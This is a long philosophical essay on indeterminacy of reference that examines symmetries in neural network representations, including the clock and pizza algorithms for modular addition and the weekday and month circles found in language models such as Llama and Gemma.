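If "/" is indeterminate, it would be chauvinistic to suppose that our own "i" is not. Field explains how "'i' refers to i" can still be true by arguing that "refers" is indeterminate too, and that the two indeterminacies are linked. Any acceptable interpretation that assigns one of the roots to "i" also has "refers" relate "i" to that root alone. So "'i' refers to i" is true on every acceptable interpretation. "'/' refers to i" is not true on all of them, because nothing in our use of "refers" links the other group's symbol to ours.

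Field's answer explains why we can fail to notice indeterminacy in our own language, and it improves on Quine's by saying what taking our words at face value involves. But it does not show that accepting indeterminacy everywhere would be harmless. In *The Price of Inscrutability*, Robert Williams argues that the permutation arguments also apply to indexicals, words such as "I" and "now" whose reference changes with the speaker or the time. He thinks this result undermines any good account of how we gain knowledge by inference, and he finds that consequence unacceptable.

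The dependence argument implies much less indeterminacy. It gives a state only the alternative contents that a symmetry allows, and it gives none to a word whose use breaks every symmetry. Someone can accept it for "i" and for the timer while holding that "London" refers to London.

### Whether there is no fact or only an unknown one

A remaining objection is that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Timothy Williamson defends a general version of this objection. He argues that Joe is either rich or not rich, and that there is a fact about which, even if Joe is a borderline case and nobody could ever discover it. Likewise, state 0 of the timer either stands for Monday or does not, and we might be unable to find out which.

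Field finds this unbelievable. Opponents accuse people like him of verificationism, the doctrine that a question nobody can settle has no answer. He replies that he, unlike them, distinguishes questions we can't answer from questions that have no factual answer. We may never be able to learn about some events deep inside a black hole, but there are still facts about them. Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that nobody can detect whether two distant events are absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there is a fact to detect. Physicists have treated that as a real disagreement.

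Field explains the difference by how confident we should be. If a calendar is in a locked box and we know nothing about how someone set it, we might give each day a probability of 1/7 of being the day that state 0 stands for, and these probabilities add up to 1. For the two roots, Field recommends a degree of belief of 0 in "/ = i" and 0 in "\ = i", but 1 in the claim that one or the other is true. On the same approach, we would give 0 to each of the seven claims about which day the timer's state 0 stands for, and 1 to the claim that it stands for one of the seven. We would then have no reason to wonder which day it was. These degrees of belief break the usual rules of probability, which Field accepts in order to keep the rest of classical logic, including "either Joe is rich or he is not".

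This describes what it is to regard a question as having no factual answer, but not when we should. For the roots, the proof that conjugation is an automorphism covers every arithmetical sentence at once, so the conclusion does not rest on failing to find a sentence that distinguishes them. A researcher who has looked only at a network's activations has weaker grounds, because the ring may be symmetric while the input table, the output layer or the training history is not, and premise 2 requires all of them to be symmetric. Even if all of them are, an opponent could reject premise 1 and hold that the state stands for Monday as a brute fact. No experiment could refute this. But a content that makes no difference to the system's make-up, past or behaviour could not help to explain any of them, which removes the usual reason for believing in it.

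### What exists and what an explanation needs

The view that the freedom is harmless concerns what an explanation has to mention, whereas the view in this section concerns which facts exist. Someone can accept the first and reject the second by saying that a calendar's state 0 stands for Monday, but that we can explain how it leads to state 1 without saying so.

Someone could instead agree both that the timer's states don't represent definite days and that, as Shea holds, explanations of success and failure need definite content. They would then say that the timer can ring too early or too late but cannot be wrong about whether today is Monday. Shea's requirement would still hold, but the indeterminacy would limit what there is to explain.

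The two views also need different evidence. To argue for harmlessness, we rename the inputs, internal states and outputs together and show that every prediction stays the same. This works for a calendar as well as for a timer, because only our descriptions change. To argue for indeterminacy, we have to hold the actual days fixed and show that another reading would fit the system's interactions with them equally well. A single connection between Mondays and state 0 can rule this out, even if an engineer can predict the ring's next state without mentioning Monday.

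## Modular addition: whether relabellings cancel between input and output

Small networks that add modulo n provide an exact test of these views. The target domain is the numbers 0 to n − 1 with addition, and its automorphisms are the multiplications worked out earlier. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output a + b modulo n. Each number is a separate token with its own row in the embedding table, and researchers can inspect every weight that connects a token to the network's internal states. Before training, nothing in the network encodes that 4 is twice 2.

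### The clock and the pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network finds its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on 30% of all pairs modulo 113. It eventually answered nearly all the remaining pairs correctly too. Its method, which later researchers named the clock algorithm, has three steps:

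1. The embedding table puts the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/n. The whole number k is the frequency of the circle. At frequency 1 the numbers follow each other in counting order, and at frequency 3 each number lies three places after the previous one.
2. The network combines the two inputs into a point at the angle 2πk(a + b)/n, using the trigonometric identities for the sine and cosine of a sum.
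3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n). When n is prime, this is largest only for the correct answer, where the angle is a whole number of turns.

The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead.

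In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second method in networks trained modulo 59. They varied the attention mechanism, which controls how much information passes between positions in the input. With ordinary attention, their networks seemed to use the clock. With constant attention, a network averaged the two embedded points, giving a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the line. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because the regions around these lines look like slices.

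In the pizza algorithm, the score for answer c is |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n). The second factor is the score in the clock algorithm. The first is close to zero when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle, since their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. For one circle of a constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for 75%.

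Researchers dispute which method networks use, but the symmetry holds for both. In each formula, a, b and c appear only multiplied by k, so if we multiply all three by some u and divide k by u, working modulo n, every score stays the same.

### One sum under six multipliers

When n = 7 and the clock has frequency 3, the embedding table puts 2 at place 6 on the circle (3 × 2 = 6) and 4 at place 5 (3 × 4 = 12, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7). Adding the angles gives 6 + 5 = 11, which is place 4. The output table also puts the correct answer, 2 + 4 = 6, at place 4 (3 × 6 = 18, which leaves remainder 4), so the network prints "6".

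A researcher who saw only the circle might number its places in order and conclude that the network had added 6 and 5 to get 4. That is also a correct sum modulo 7. The same thing happens with every other multiplier:

| Multiplier | 2 becomes | 4 becomes | Their sum | 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
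| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree because u(a + b) = ua + ub. If the researcher also recorded which sum state each pair of input states leads to, labelling the states with any of the six multipliers would give a correct addition table. The researcher therefore can't tell from the hidden layer which multiplier is right, however many pairs they try.

The embedding table puts the token for 1 at place 3, so the frequency is 3. The output table gives the same frequency, since it also puts the answer 1 at place 3. In effect, the embedding multiplies by 3 and the output layer divides by 3. Dividing by 3 modulo 7 is the same as multiplying by 5, so the output layer turns place 4 into 5 × 4 = 20, or 6 modulo 7.

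The relabelling cancels only because the two tables agree. If the output table had frequency 1, it would put the answer 4 at place 4, and the network would print "4" when asked for 2 + 4. Nanda and colleagues checked the input and output ends of their network separately. They found noticeable strength at six frequencies in the embedding table and at five of those six in the weights leading to the output.

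Multipliers also come in pairs, because a circle with frequency k is the mirror image of one with frequency n − k. We see one or the other depending on which axis we draw first, so Nanda and colleagues needed to plot only 56 frequencies for 113 numbers. Modulo 7, the six multipliers correspond to three frequencies, each read in two directions.

### Shifts do not cancel in the same way

For the weekday network, shifting all the days by one left every prediction unchanged. Addition modulo 7 behaves differently because both inputs belong to the domain, so both shift. If we reread every number as the next one, 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 3 + 5 = 0, but 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. To get the correct sum, we have to shift the outputs by two instead of one.

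We can shift the first input by s and the second by t as long as we shift the output by s + t. If the two inputs and the output may each have a different reading, a modulo 7 network has 6 × 7 × 7 = 294 readings that preserve addition. If both inputs use the same embedding table, s and t must be equal, and 42 readings remain. If the output must also have the same reading as the inputs, only the six multipliers remain.

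The network does not impose this last condition. Nanda and colleagues kept the embedding and output tables separate, so no weight connects the input token "6" with the output token "6". They are the same number because we write them the same way. Without this shared notation, their network modulo 113 would have 112 × 113 = 12,656 readings.

The same sum of shifts appears in the individual neurons. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe a "simple neuron" by a frequency f, a shift for each input and a positive strength α. With a and b as the inputs and c as a possible answer, its three connections are:

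- from the first input: cos(2πf(a − s_A)/n)
- from the second input: cos(2πf(b − s_B)/n)
- to the output: α cos(2πf(c − s_A − s_B)/n)

In a network that adds modulo 7, a neuron with s_A = 2 and s_B = 4 responds most strongly to the inputs 2 and 4 and boosts the answer 6 most. Its output shift is the sum of its two input shifts, as it must be for the neuron to contribute to correct sums. If we relabel the inputs by a shift, each neuron's values of s_A and s_B change, but the formula keeps its form.

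He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same relation in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a network of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, with both inputs passing through the same weights. Each neuron's output phase (its shift expressed as an angle) was twice its input phase. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes networks with separate weights for the two inputs, where the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases.

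He and colleagues also found that the neurons sharing a frequency had phases spread almost evenly round the circle. With an even spread, the hidden neurons as a group do not mark which state is 0. McCracken and colleagues tested this kind of symmetry by moving both inputs of a trained network up by 2. The scores contributed by each group of neurons moved up by about 4, though the match was poorer for a group that had just four neurons.

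### Several circles leave one choice

One of the constant-attention networks that Zhong and colleagues studied had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. They read these numbers off the embedding. On the first circle, for example, the tokens for 0 and 1 are 17 places apart. Without the tokens, each circle on its own is 59 evenly spaced points, and any of 58 multipliers would fit it. If each multiplier were independent of the others, the three circles would allow 58 × 58 × 58 = 195,112 combinations.

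But each number has a position on all three circles, so a researcher can see which positions occur together. Adding 7 to a number moves it one place along the first circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. It also moves the number 21 places along the second circle and 13 along the third. Once the researcher has picked a direction for each circle, these ratios are visible in the unlabelled activations. Choosing a multiplier for one circle then fixes the multipliers for the other two, so only 58 readings remain.

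The ratios are part of how the network gets its answers. On the first circle, the nearest rivals of the correct answer are the numbers 7 above and 7 below it. With the clock's formula, each rival scores 0.99 and the correct answer scores 1, so a little noise could reverse their order. On the other two circles, each rival scores −0.62 and 0.19. If all three circles count equally, each rival totals 0.56 and the correct answer totals 3. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%. With three it was 91.4%, and the full network, which also had three weaker circles, reached 100%.

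The ratios also explain why plots of the embeddings in some networks showed loops and lines instead of circles, a question Zhong and colleagues left open. McCracken and colleagues found that these plots paired directions from two different frequencies. In a network trained modulo 91, plotting two directions of frequency 8 gave a circle, but plotting one of frequency 35 against one of frequency 8 gave a looping curve called a Lissajous figure. The curve's shape depends on how the two frequencies are related, so it gives information about their relative multiplier that neither frequency's circle gives alone.

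When the modulus is composite, some circles put several numbers in the same place. With modulus 91, the circle of frequency 35 has only 13 places, because 35 and 91 are both divisible by 7. Each place holds the seven numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 13. A state on that circle therefore stands for a set of seven numbers on every reading, and the network needs other circles to distinguish them. McCracken and colleagues compare this with the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine a number modulo 91. They argue that all the networks they studied combine circles in an approximate version of this scheme, even when the modulus is prime and no circle puts two numbers in exactly the same place.

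### Explaining the mechanism without the frequency

To compare neurons from different networks, McCracken and colleagues first removed differences in frequency. For a neuron of frequency f, they calculated a step size d for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, and rearranged the numbers in steps of d. Modulo 7, frequency 3 has step size 5, which puts the numbers in the order 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2. Plotted in this order, the neuron's response is a single smooth wave, as if its frequency were 1. When f shared a factor with n, they first divided both by that factor.

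They describe the rearrangement as an isomorphism. When f and n share no factor, it is an automorphism of addition modulo n, so the rearranged neuron adds as before. They applied it to one neuron each from a clock network, a pizza network and a plain feedforward network without attention. After the rearrangement, all three neurons showed the same single wave, although Zhong and colleagues had presented the first two networks as using different algorithms.

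This description of neurons also held in larger tests. When McCracken and colleagues replaced every neuron in feedforward networks of one to four hidden layers with a fitted combination of sine waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, layers after the first needed extra terms that depend directly on a + b. About a quarter of the training runs contained some neurons that mix several frequencies, and rearranging the numbers cannot turn such a mixture into a single wave.

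Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, used the same rearrangement to work out what shape the hidden states must form. They considered all the neurons of one frequency together, so that each pair of inputs modulo 59 gives one point. If each neuron has the same shift for both inputs, the points fill a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two shifts are independent, the points form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), with one circle for each input.

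They checked this in hundreds of trained networks, partly by counting holes. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two kinds of loop. Networks that join the two embeddings end to end had a torus in the first layer. Most of the others, including the original clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, had a disc. In both cases, the output scores formed a circle or a ring with some width. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. This makes the 2023 contrast between clock and pizza look more like a difference in description than in mechanism.

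These shapes give a hidden layer more states than the one per number in the simple picture. The torus has a point for each of the 3,481 ordered pairs, while the disc has only 1,770 points because pairs such as 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 share one. A ring of 59 answers appears only later in the network. Counting holes can't show which number is which, since moving the labels around doesn't change the shape. The hole count is therefore even less sensitive to content than the addition table, which rules out all but a few relabellings.

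### The same mechanism can multiply

A network can multiply using the same steps as modular addition if its tables match numbers to angles differently. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. Each of these numbers is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 17 modulo 113. Nguyen found that the embedding places each number on circles according to its exponent, and the network then adds the angles and reads off the answer.

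Earlier researchers had missed this because they listed the numbers in counting order, where the network seemed to use every frequency about equally. The concentration of the frequencies, measured from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (fully concentrated), was 0.07 in counting order and 0.58 in order of exponents. With the numbers in order of exponents, 496 of the 512 neurons responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none in counting order.

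The exponents depend on the base, which is 3 here but could be any of 48 numbers. With 3 as the base, Nguyen reports the frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. With 17 as the base, the same network has the frequencies 10, 40, 11 and 56, and the concentration is still 0.58. The frequency 56 never changes because it only separates even exponents from odd ones, and changing the base doesn't change whether a number's exponent is even or odd. So the choice of base doesn't affect how clearly the mechanism appears, but listing the numbers in counting order hides it.

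Without the tables, a researcher could not tell whether this hidden layer was multiplying modulo 113 or adding modulo 112. Shagrir's gate, which computes AND or OR depending on what high voltage means, has the same ambiguity. This ambiguity is greater than the one among the six multipliers, which do not change the operation.

### Why training matches the tables

Multiplying every number in the full list of correct sums by the same multiplier only rearranges the list, so the task doesn't favour any multiplier. The random initial weights don't favour any token either. For a prime modulus, multiplication can turn any frequency into any other, so all frequencies should be equally common over many runs.

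McCracken and colleagues found that frequencies were evenly distributed across 100,000 runs with the prime modulus 89. In a composite modulus, multiplication cannot turn a frequency that shares a factor with the modulus into one that doesn't, so the argument allows some frequencies to be more common than others. The frequencies were still evenly distributed modulo 91, but modulo 66, those that map different numbers to exactly the same point were more common.

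According to He and colleagues, a neuron's random initial weights determine its frequency. The weights contain all frequencies, and each grows during training. The one that starts strong, with its input and output phases already close to the required relation, grows fastest and comes to dominate.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of frequencies and phases between the two tables to the statistics of the training data rather than to chance. For modular addition, these statistics amount to shifts round a circle, so each frequency develops almost independently of the others. Input and output waves of the same frequency can then strengthen each other.

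Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, argue that in networks trained modulo 97, the output weights for the answers first spread out into a regular polygon, and the embeddings then line up with it. Their proof determines the polygon only up to a rotation. The quantity that the polygon minimises is also the same whatever order the answers take round it. Only the requirement that the sums come out right restricts that order, and it allows equal steps of any size.

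### What the four views can claim

Researchers can discard only the overall multiplier of a network's frequencies, because explaining why the wrong answers lose requires the ratios between them. McCracken and colleagues made different networks comparable by discarding the frequency, which could be cited as evidence that the freedom is harmless, but they rearranged the numbers separately for each frequency. No single rearrangement turns 17, 3 and 44 all into 1. Multiplying by 7, for example, turns them into 1, 21 and 13.

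We also need the frequency itself to state some predictions in terms of numbers. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. By their formula, the worst pairs are those on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which differ by 26 on the circle of frequency 17, by 10 on the circle of frequency 3 and by 2 on the circle of frequency 44. A user would need to know the frequency to work out which sums to avoid, since "opposite points fail" is true at every frequency.

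Critics who think content is missing can cite the network with mismatched tables. It has the same seven states in the same order as the ordinary network and adds the angles in the same way, yet it prints "4" for 2 + 4, so the hidden layer can't explain why the ordinary network is right. But the example doesn't show that success depends on a certain hidden state standing for 6. Any of the six multipliers would give right answers if both tables used it, so the ordinary network succeeds because its tables agree.

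The view that outside contact removes the freedom fits these networks well, at least for the tokens. Zhong and colleagues read a frequency from the positions of 0 and 1, which gave them two anchors, exactly the number needed when the modulus is prime and both the multiplier and the starting point are unknown. Because training matches the tables, anchors at the input and at the output give the same reading, so the conflict in the calendar that printed the wrong day does not arise.

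The tables tie states to tokens but leave open what ties the tokens to numbers. Suppose we replaced the numerals in the full list of sums modulo 7 with seven arbitrary shapes. Someone who studied the list could identify the shape for 0, because adding it changes nothing, but could not tell whether another shape was 1 or 3. The network's training data leave the same ambiguity. Someone who holds that there was never more content can therefore say that the network represents numbers only up to a multiplier, much as the isolated mathematicians' "/" stood for a square root of −1 without standing for i in particular.

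Our own use of numerals breaks this symmetry, because we use "1" to count one thing and "3" to count three. The network's states stand for definite numbers if the engineers' intended meanings for the tokens count as part of the network's use. If only the training data and the weights count, the states stand for definite tokens but not definite numbers. The multiplier symmetry is also special to a closed task like this one, since a language model such as Llama, which adds in base 10, learns from text that also uses numerals for prices and dates.

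## How symmetric the weekday and month circles in language models are

The symmetries of modular addition are exact, but language models learn about days and months from ordinary text, where Christmas always falls in December and many offices close on Sunday. So the arguments about shifting the week or the year apply to these models only to the extent that the days, or the months, are interchangeable in that text.

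### How word counts produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to how often words occur near each other. They take the frequency with which two words appear together, subtract the frequency expected by chance, and divide by the average of the two. The result is zero for words that appear together as often as chance predicts and positive for words that do so more often. Word-embedding models, which are related to language models but simpler, give each word one fixed point and learn points that reproduce a table of these values as closely as possible.

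Now suppose that the value for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February score the same as November and December. Each row of the table is then the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table a circulant matrix. Here is a small one with invented values for the four seasons:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
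|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The model takes its coordinates from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per season, that is only scaled when the table multiplies it. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For the list 1, 0, −1, 0, the spring row gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and the summer row gives 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 0. The other two rows give −1 and 0, so the list is unchanged and its eigenvalue is 1. The list 0, 1, 0, −1 also has eigenvalue 1. These two lists are the cosines and sines of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so using them as coordinates puts the seasons at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. Of the two remaining eigenvectors, one has the same value for every season and only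 moves the whole circle, and the other has eigenvalue 0.

The same holds for any number n of items. Let C(d) be the entry for two items d places apart, and let θ be a whole number of full turns divided by n.

1. To multiply the table by the list cos(jθ), the row for item j adds up C(d) times the value at each item d places away. Most distances occur twice, at j + d and at j − d.
2. By a standard identity, cos((j + d)θ) + cos((j − d)θ) = 2 cos(dθ) cos(jθ).
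3. Every term is therefore cos(jθ) times something that does not depend on j, so the list comes back scaled. The sines come back with the same scaling factor, which makes the figure a circle and not an ellipse.

For twelve months, the slowest wave moves 30° per month and the next one 60°. Karkada and colleagues found that in English Wikipedia the values fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. This gives the slowest wave the largest eigenvalue, so a plot of the two most important directions shows a plain circle with the months in order. Their proof covers word-embedding models. They also found the predicted shapes inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, but did not prove that the shapes must appear there.

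### What gives the circle a direction

Counts of how often words occur near each other ignore word order. "January" is near "February" exactly as often as "February" is near "January", so C(d) and C(−d) are equal. Reversing the order of the months therefore leaves the table of counts unchanged, just as shifting them does. If a model learned only these counts, its circle would show which months are neighbours but not which direction is forward in time.

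Statistics about order can distinguish the two directions around a circle. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) analyses a process that moves around a ring, forward at one rate and backward at another. Its transition table has eigenvalues with an imaginary part only when the two rates differ. Suppose that after mentioning Monday, writers mention Tuesday next 30% of the time and Sunday 10% of the time, and likewise for the other days. Reversing the week would swap the two percentages, so only the seven shifts would preserve the table of these frequencies.

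Language models train on statistics of this kind because they learn to predict the next piece of text. Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, give the example of a project that starts on Saturday. The text might say it finishes on Sunday in 50% of cases, Monday in 30% and Tuesday in 20%. If these percentages shift with the starting day, the data are symmetric under the seven shifts of the week but not under any reflection. For such data, they prove that in a simplified model that keeps only the last layer, the best score for each answer depends only on the number of days from the start to the answer, counted in one direction.

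In the same model, the direction of the week lies in how the starting days line up with the answers. The similarity between two output days depends only on how many days apart they are, and so does the similarity between two starting days. Similarity is symmetric, so neither set of points has a direction by itself. Although the network never reverses the order of the days, a researcher who studied only the ring of output weights could therefore still read the week backwards.

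So word order removes the reflections, but it leaves all the shifts in place. Removing those takes a difference between one day and another.

### How closely the months fit

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how symmetric the months are in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They took a table with an entry for each pair of months and averaged the entries for pairs the same distance apart. This gave seven averages, for distances of 0 to 6 months, which accounted for 87% of the variation in the table (R² = 0.87). Points calculated from the averages also matched the actual embeddings well. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two points lie in the same direction, was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the names of the months.

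To write down their prediction, they number the months from a base point, which can be any month. The entry for April and June is the same whether April is number 0 or number 3, and they prove that the predicted embeddings don't depend on the choice either. They call a set like the months a torsor, which means that the steps between its members are definite but no member is the natural zero.

We could renumber the rows of any table, even one in which December had nothing in common with the other months, so this freedom does not by itself show that the months are alike. Symmetry also requires the table to have the same pattern from every starting month, so that January's values for the months one, two and three places later equal April's. The seven averages can't test this for a particular month, because averaging over all twelve starting months hides the differences between them. Evidence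 of those differences would be in the 13% of the variation that the averages leave unexplained.

On the circle itself, the median step from one month to the next was 31°, and even spacing would make every step 30°. This is weak evidence that the months are evenly spaced, because twelve steps once around a circle average 30° however uneven they are, and the median can be close to that average even if some steps are short and others long. On the second circle, where an even step is 60°, the median was 66°.

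The eigenvalues are a more sensitive test of symmetry. Perfect symmetry would make them equal within each pair of sine and cosine waves. Storan and colleagues found 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Coordinates grow with the square root of the eigenvalue, so the first pair traces an oval about 1.17 times as long as it is wide. A circle of twelve evenly spaced points has 24 symmetries, but an oval has at most four: doing nothing, a half turn, and two reflections. If the measurements are exact, they rule out most of the freedom to relabel the months. But some of the difference may be noise, because each month's name occurred only about 3,000 times in the sample.

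Both teams also dealt with the worst exception, May, before measuring the fit. Because "may" is also a common English verb, the word occurred 19,115 times in the sample, about six times as often as the other months' names. Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 occurrences next to numbers or other months, which raised the average cosine from 0.90 to 0.96. Karkada and colleagues left May out when they calculated the plane of the circle for their word embeddings. These adjustments make sense for a theory about months, but an accident of spelling can single out a month as effectively as a fact about the calendar. In Gemma, the distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

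### What could mark one month out

Holidays and seasons are probably part of the unexplained remainder. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of the words found in passages of Wikipedia and then reconstruct them. The network had fewer internal dimensions than words, so words had to share directions. The months formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. The network used this arrangement, so that "December" in a passage helped it reconstruct "Christmas". No other month has that relation to Christmas, so shifting December's state to January would break it.

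Seasonal words also help form the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues erased the information about which months occur near each other by setting every month-to-month co-occurrence entry to the value for unrelated words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover it.

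The words that break the symmetry nevertheless produce a symmetric figure. In the mathematical model that explains this result, seasonal words are spread evenly through the year, and each has the same rise and fall around its own peak. Shifting the months forward by one and replacing each seasonal word with one that peaks a month later would then leave the table unchanged. Real vocabulary has no such replacements. For example, no January word has the same connections to "tree", "carol" and "Santa" as "Christmas" does. A symmetry of the twelve months alone is therefore not necessarily a symmetry of the language that contains them.

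Historical years don't form a cycle, but a similar theory predicts that their embeddings lie on a smooth curve if only the interval between two years matters. The embeddings follow this curve except for kinks at the years of the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the large number of articles about the wars. Someone who saw the curve without dates could use the kinks to find 1914 and 1939.

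The weekend is the obvious exception to the week's symmetry. In the project example, symmetry would require the percentages to be the same for every starting day, but few people who start work on a Friday finish it on a Saturday. Even a slight preference for finishing on weekdays would break the symmetry. Once the weekend can be told apart from the other days, the order in which the days follow each other is enough to identify every day.

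Not every departure from symmetry marks a month in this way. Any finite sample of text will give twelve slightly different rows, just as twelve fair dice thrown a thousand times each will give different totals. To separate noise from real differences, one could split the text in half and compare what the averages leave unexplained in each half. December's connection with Christmas should appear in both, whereas noise should differ between them.

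### Seven states, not a continuous ring

Pictures of weekday circles usually include a smooth line through the seven days. If every point on that line stood for a moment of the week, with noon on Monday partway between the starts of Monday and Tuesday, we could rotate the circle by any amount, shifting the content of every point by a day, an hour or a second.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether the line has any such content, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each weekday and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then moved an activation along the curve in equal steps at an early layer and measured how the later layers changed. The steps had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, where the later layers were 3.71 times as sensitive to a small move along the curve as they were at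 the days themselves. The ratio was 6.68 in Mistral-7B but only 1.34 in the older GPT-2 XL. Higher sensitivity between days is what one would expect if the weekdays were seven separate states with boundaries between them.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the stretches between days on the weekday circle represent the time of day. Earlier researchers had suggested this because phrases like "early morning" push the model's state slightly towards the previous day. In sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the circle. The time moved states round the circle by at most 6.3°, and phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. In a second test, the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the state up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the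 predicted time by about a minute. A move of the same length off the circle, in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by between one and two hours.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle either. When a sentence said that a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the state usually lined up with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. The researchers also tested 49,678 short passages of natural text ending in a weekday. The states varied widely with the preceding words. But when the researchers replaced the final weekday with each of the other six, they found that all seven states had shifted together and the circle had hardly turned.

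These results leave much less freedom. With seven states, a shift by three hours would move the contents to positions the model doesn't use, so only the seven shifts by whole days remain, along with the reflections if the week may also run backwards. Requiring the positions to match exactly would leave even fewer symmetries, because neighbouring days in the model are between 44° and 60° apart, not 51.4° as on a regular ring. A rotation that moved the seven states onto one another would also move each gap onto another gap. Because seven is prime, repeating the rotation would move each gap onto every other, so all the gaps would have to be equal. They are not, so no rotation preserves the positions exactly, and at most one reflection does.

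Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model normally uses, and that weekdays are especially likely to have separate states because there are only seven. The year may be different, because when Karkada and colleagues treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates formed their own closed curve. So positions between the months can have content where the text has names for them, though the number of names is still finite.

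### Whether a near-symmetry leaves the content open

Uneven gaps between the states help identify which state is Monday only if the week has matching irregularities. If we compare the model's ring with an ideal week in which all the steps are equal, every reading fits imperfectly, but all seven shifts fit equally badly, because shifting the ideal week leaves it unchanged. Suppose instead that people wrote about Saturday and Sunday as the most similar pair of neighbours, and the ring had its narrowest gap between their states. A reading that put that gap between Tuesday and Wednesday would then fit worse. So whether the gaps help depends, once again, on which relations count as part of the week.

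If the relevant facts include the facts about days and months that appear in text, the argument for indeterminacy fails. It needs a symmetry that leaves all the relevant facts unchanged, and this one holds for only 87% of the variation. The readings therefore don't have equal support. The right reading may be only slightly better than the others, which would make it hard to find but no less right.

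A defender of indeterminacy can object that if any irregularity could settle which month a state represents, random noise in the training text could make a state stand for December, which is hard to believe. The requirement that a system must exploit a correspondence offers a reply, because it counts only the irregularities that the system's success depends on. The link between "December" and "Christmas" counts in the network that Prieto and colleagues trained, since the network relies on the link to reconstruct its input. A few degrees of unevenness that no later layer responds to would not count, even if it came from a real feature of the text.

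By this standard, the month circle in a model that has learned about Christmas, summer and harvests seems indeterminate only because its twelve states are studied apart from the words they help to predict. The circle could still be really indeterminate for a part of the model that uses only the intervals between months, for example to work out which month comes five months after November. For such a part, all twelve shifts would be equally good, however strongly the rest of the model associates December with Christmas. Finding out whether language models contain a part like this would take experiments that intervene on the circle while the model calculates.

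## Whether language models use the symmetry of the circle when they calculate

A language model could answer "What month is six months after August?" in two ways. It could start at August on its circle of months and go halfway round to February, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. The first method has the symmetry of the circle because it works the same way from every month, while the second depends on counting the months from January. Researchers have intervened on several models during such calculations and found the second method in the model they have examined most closely.

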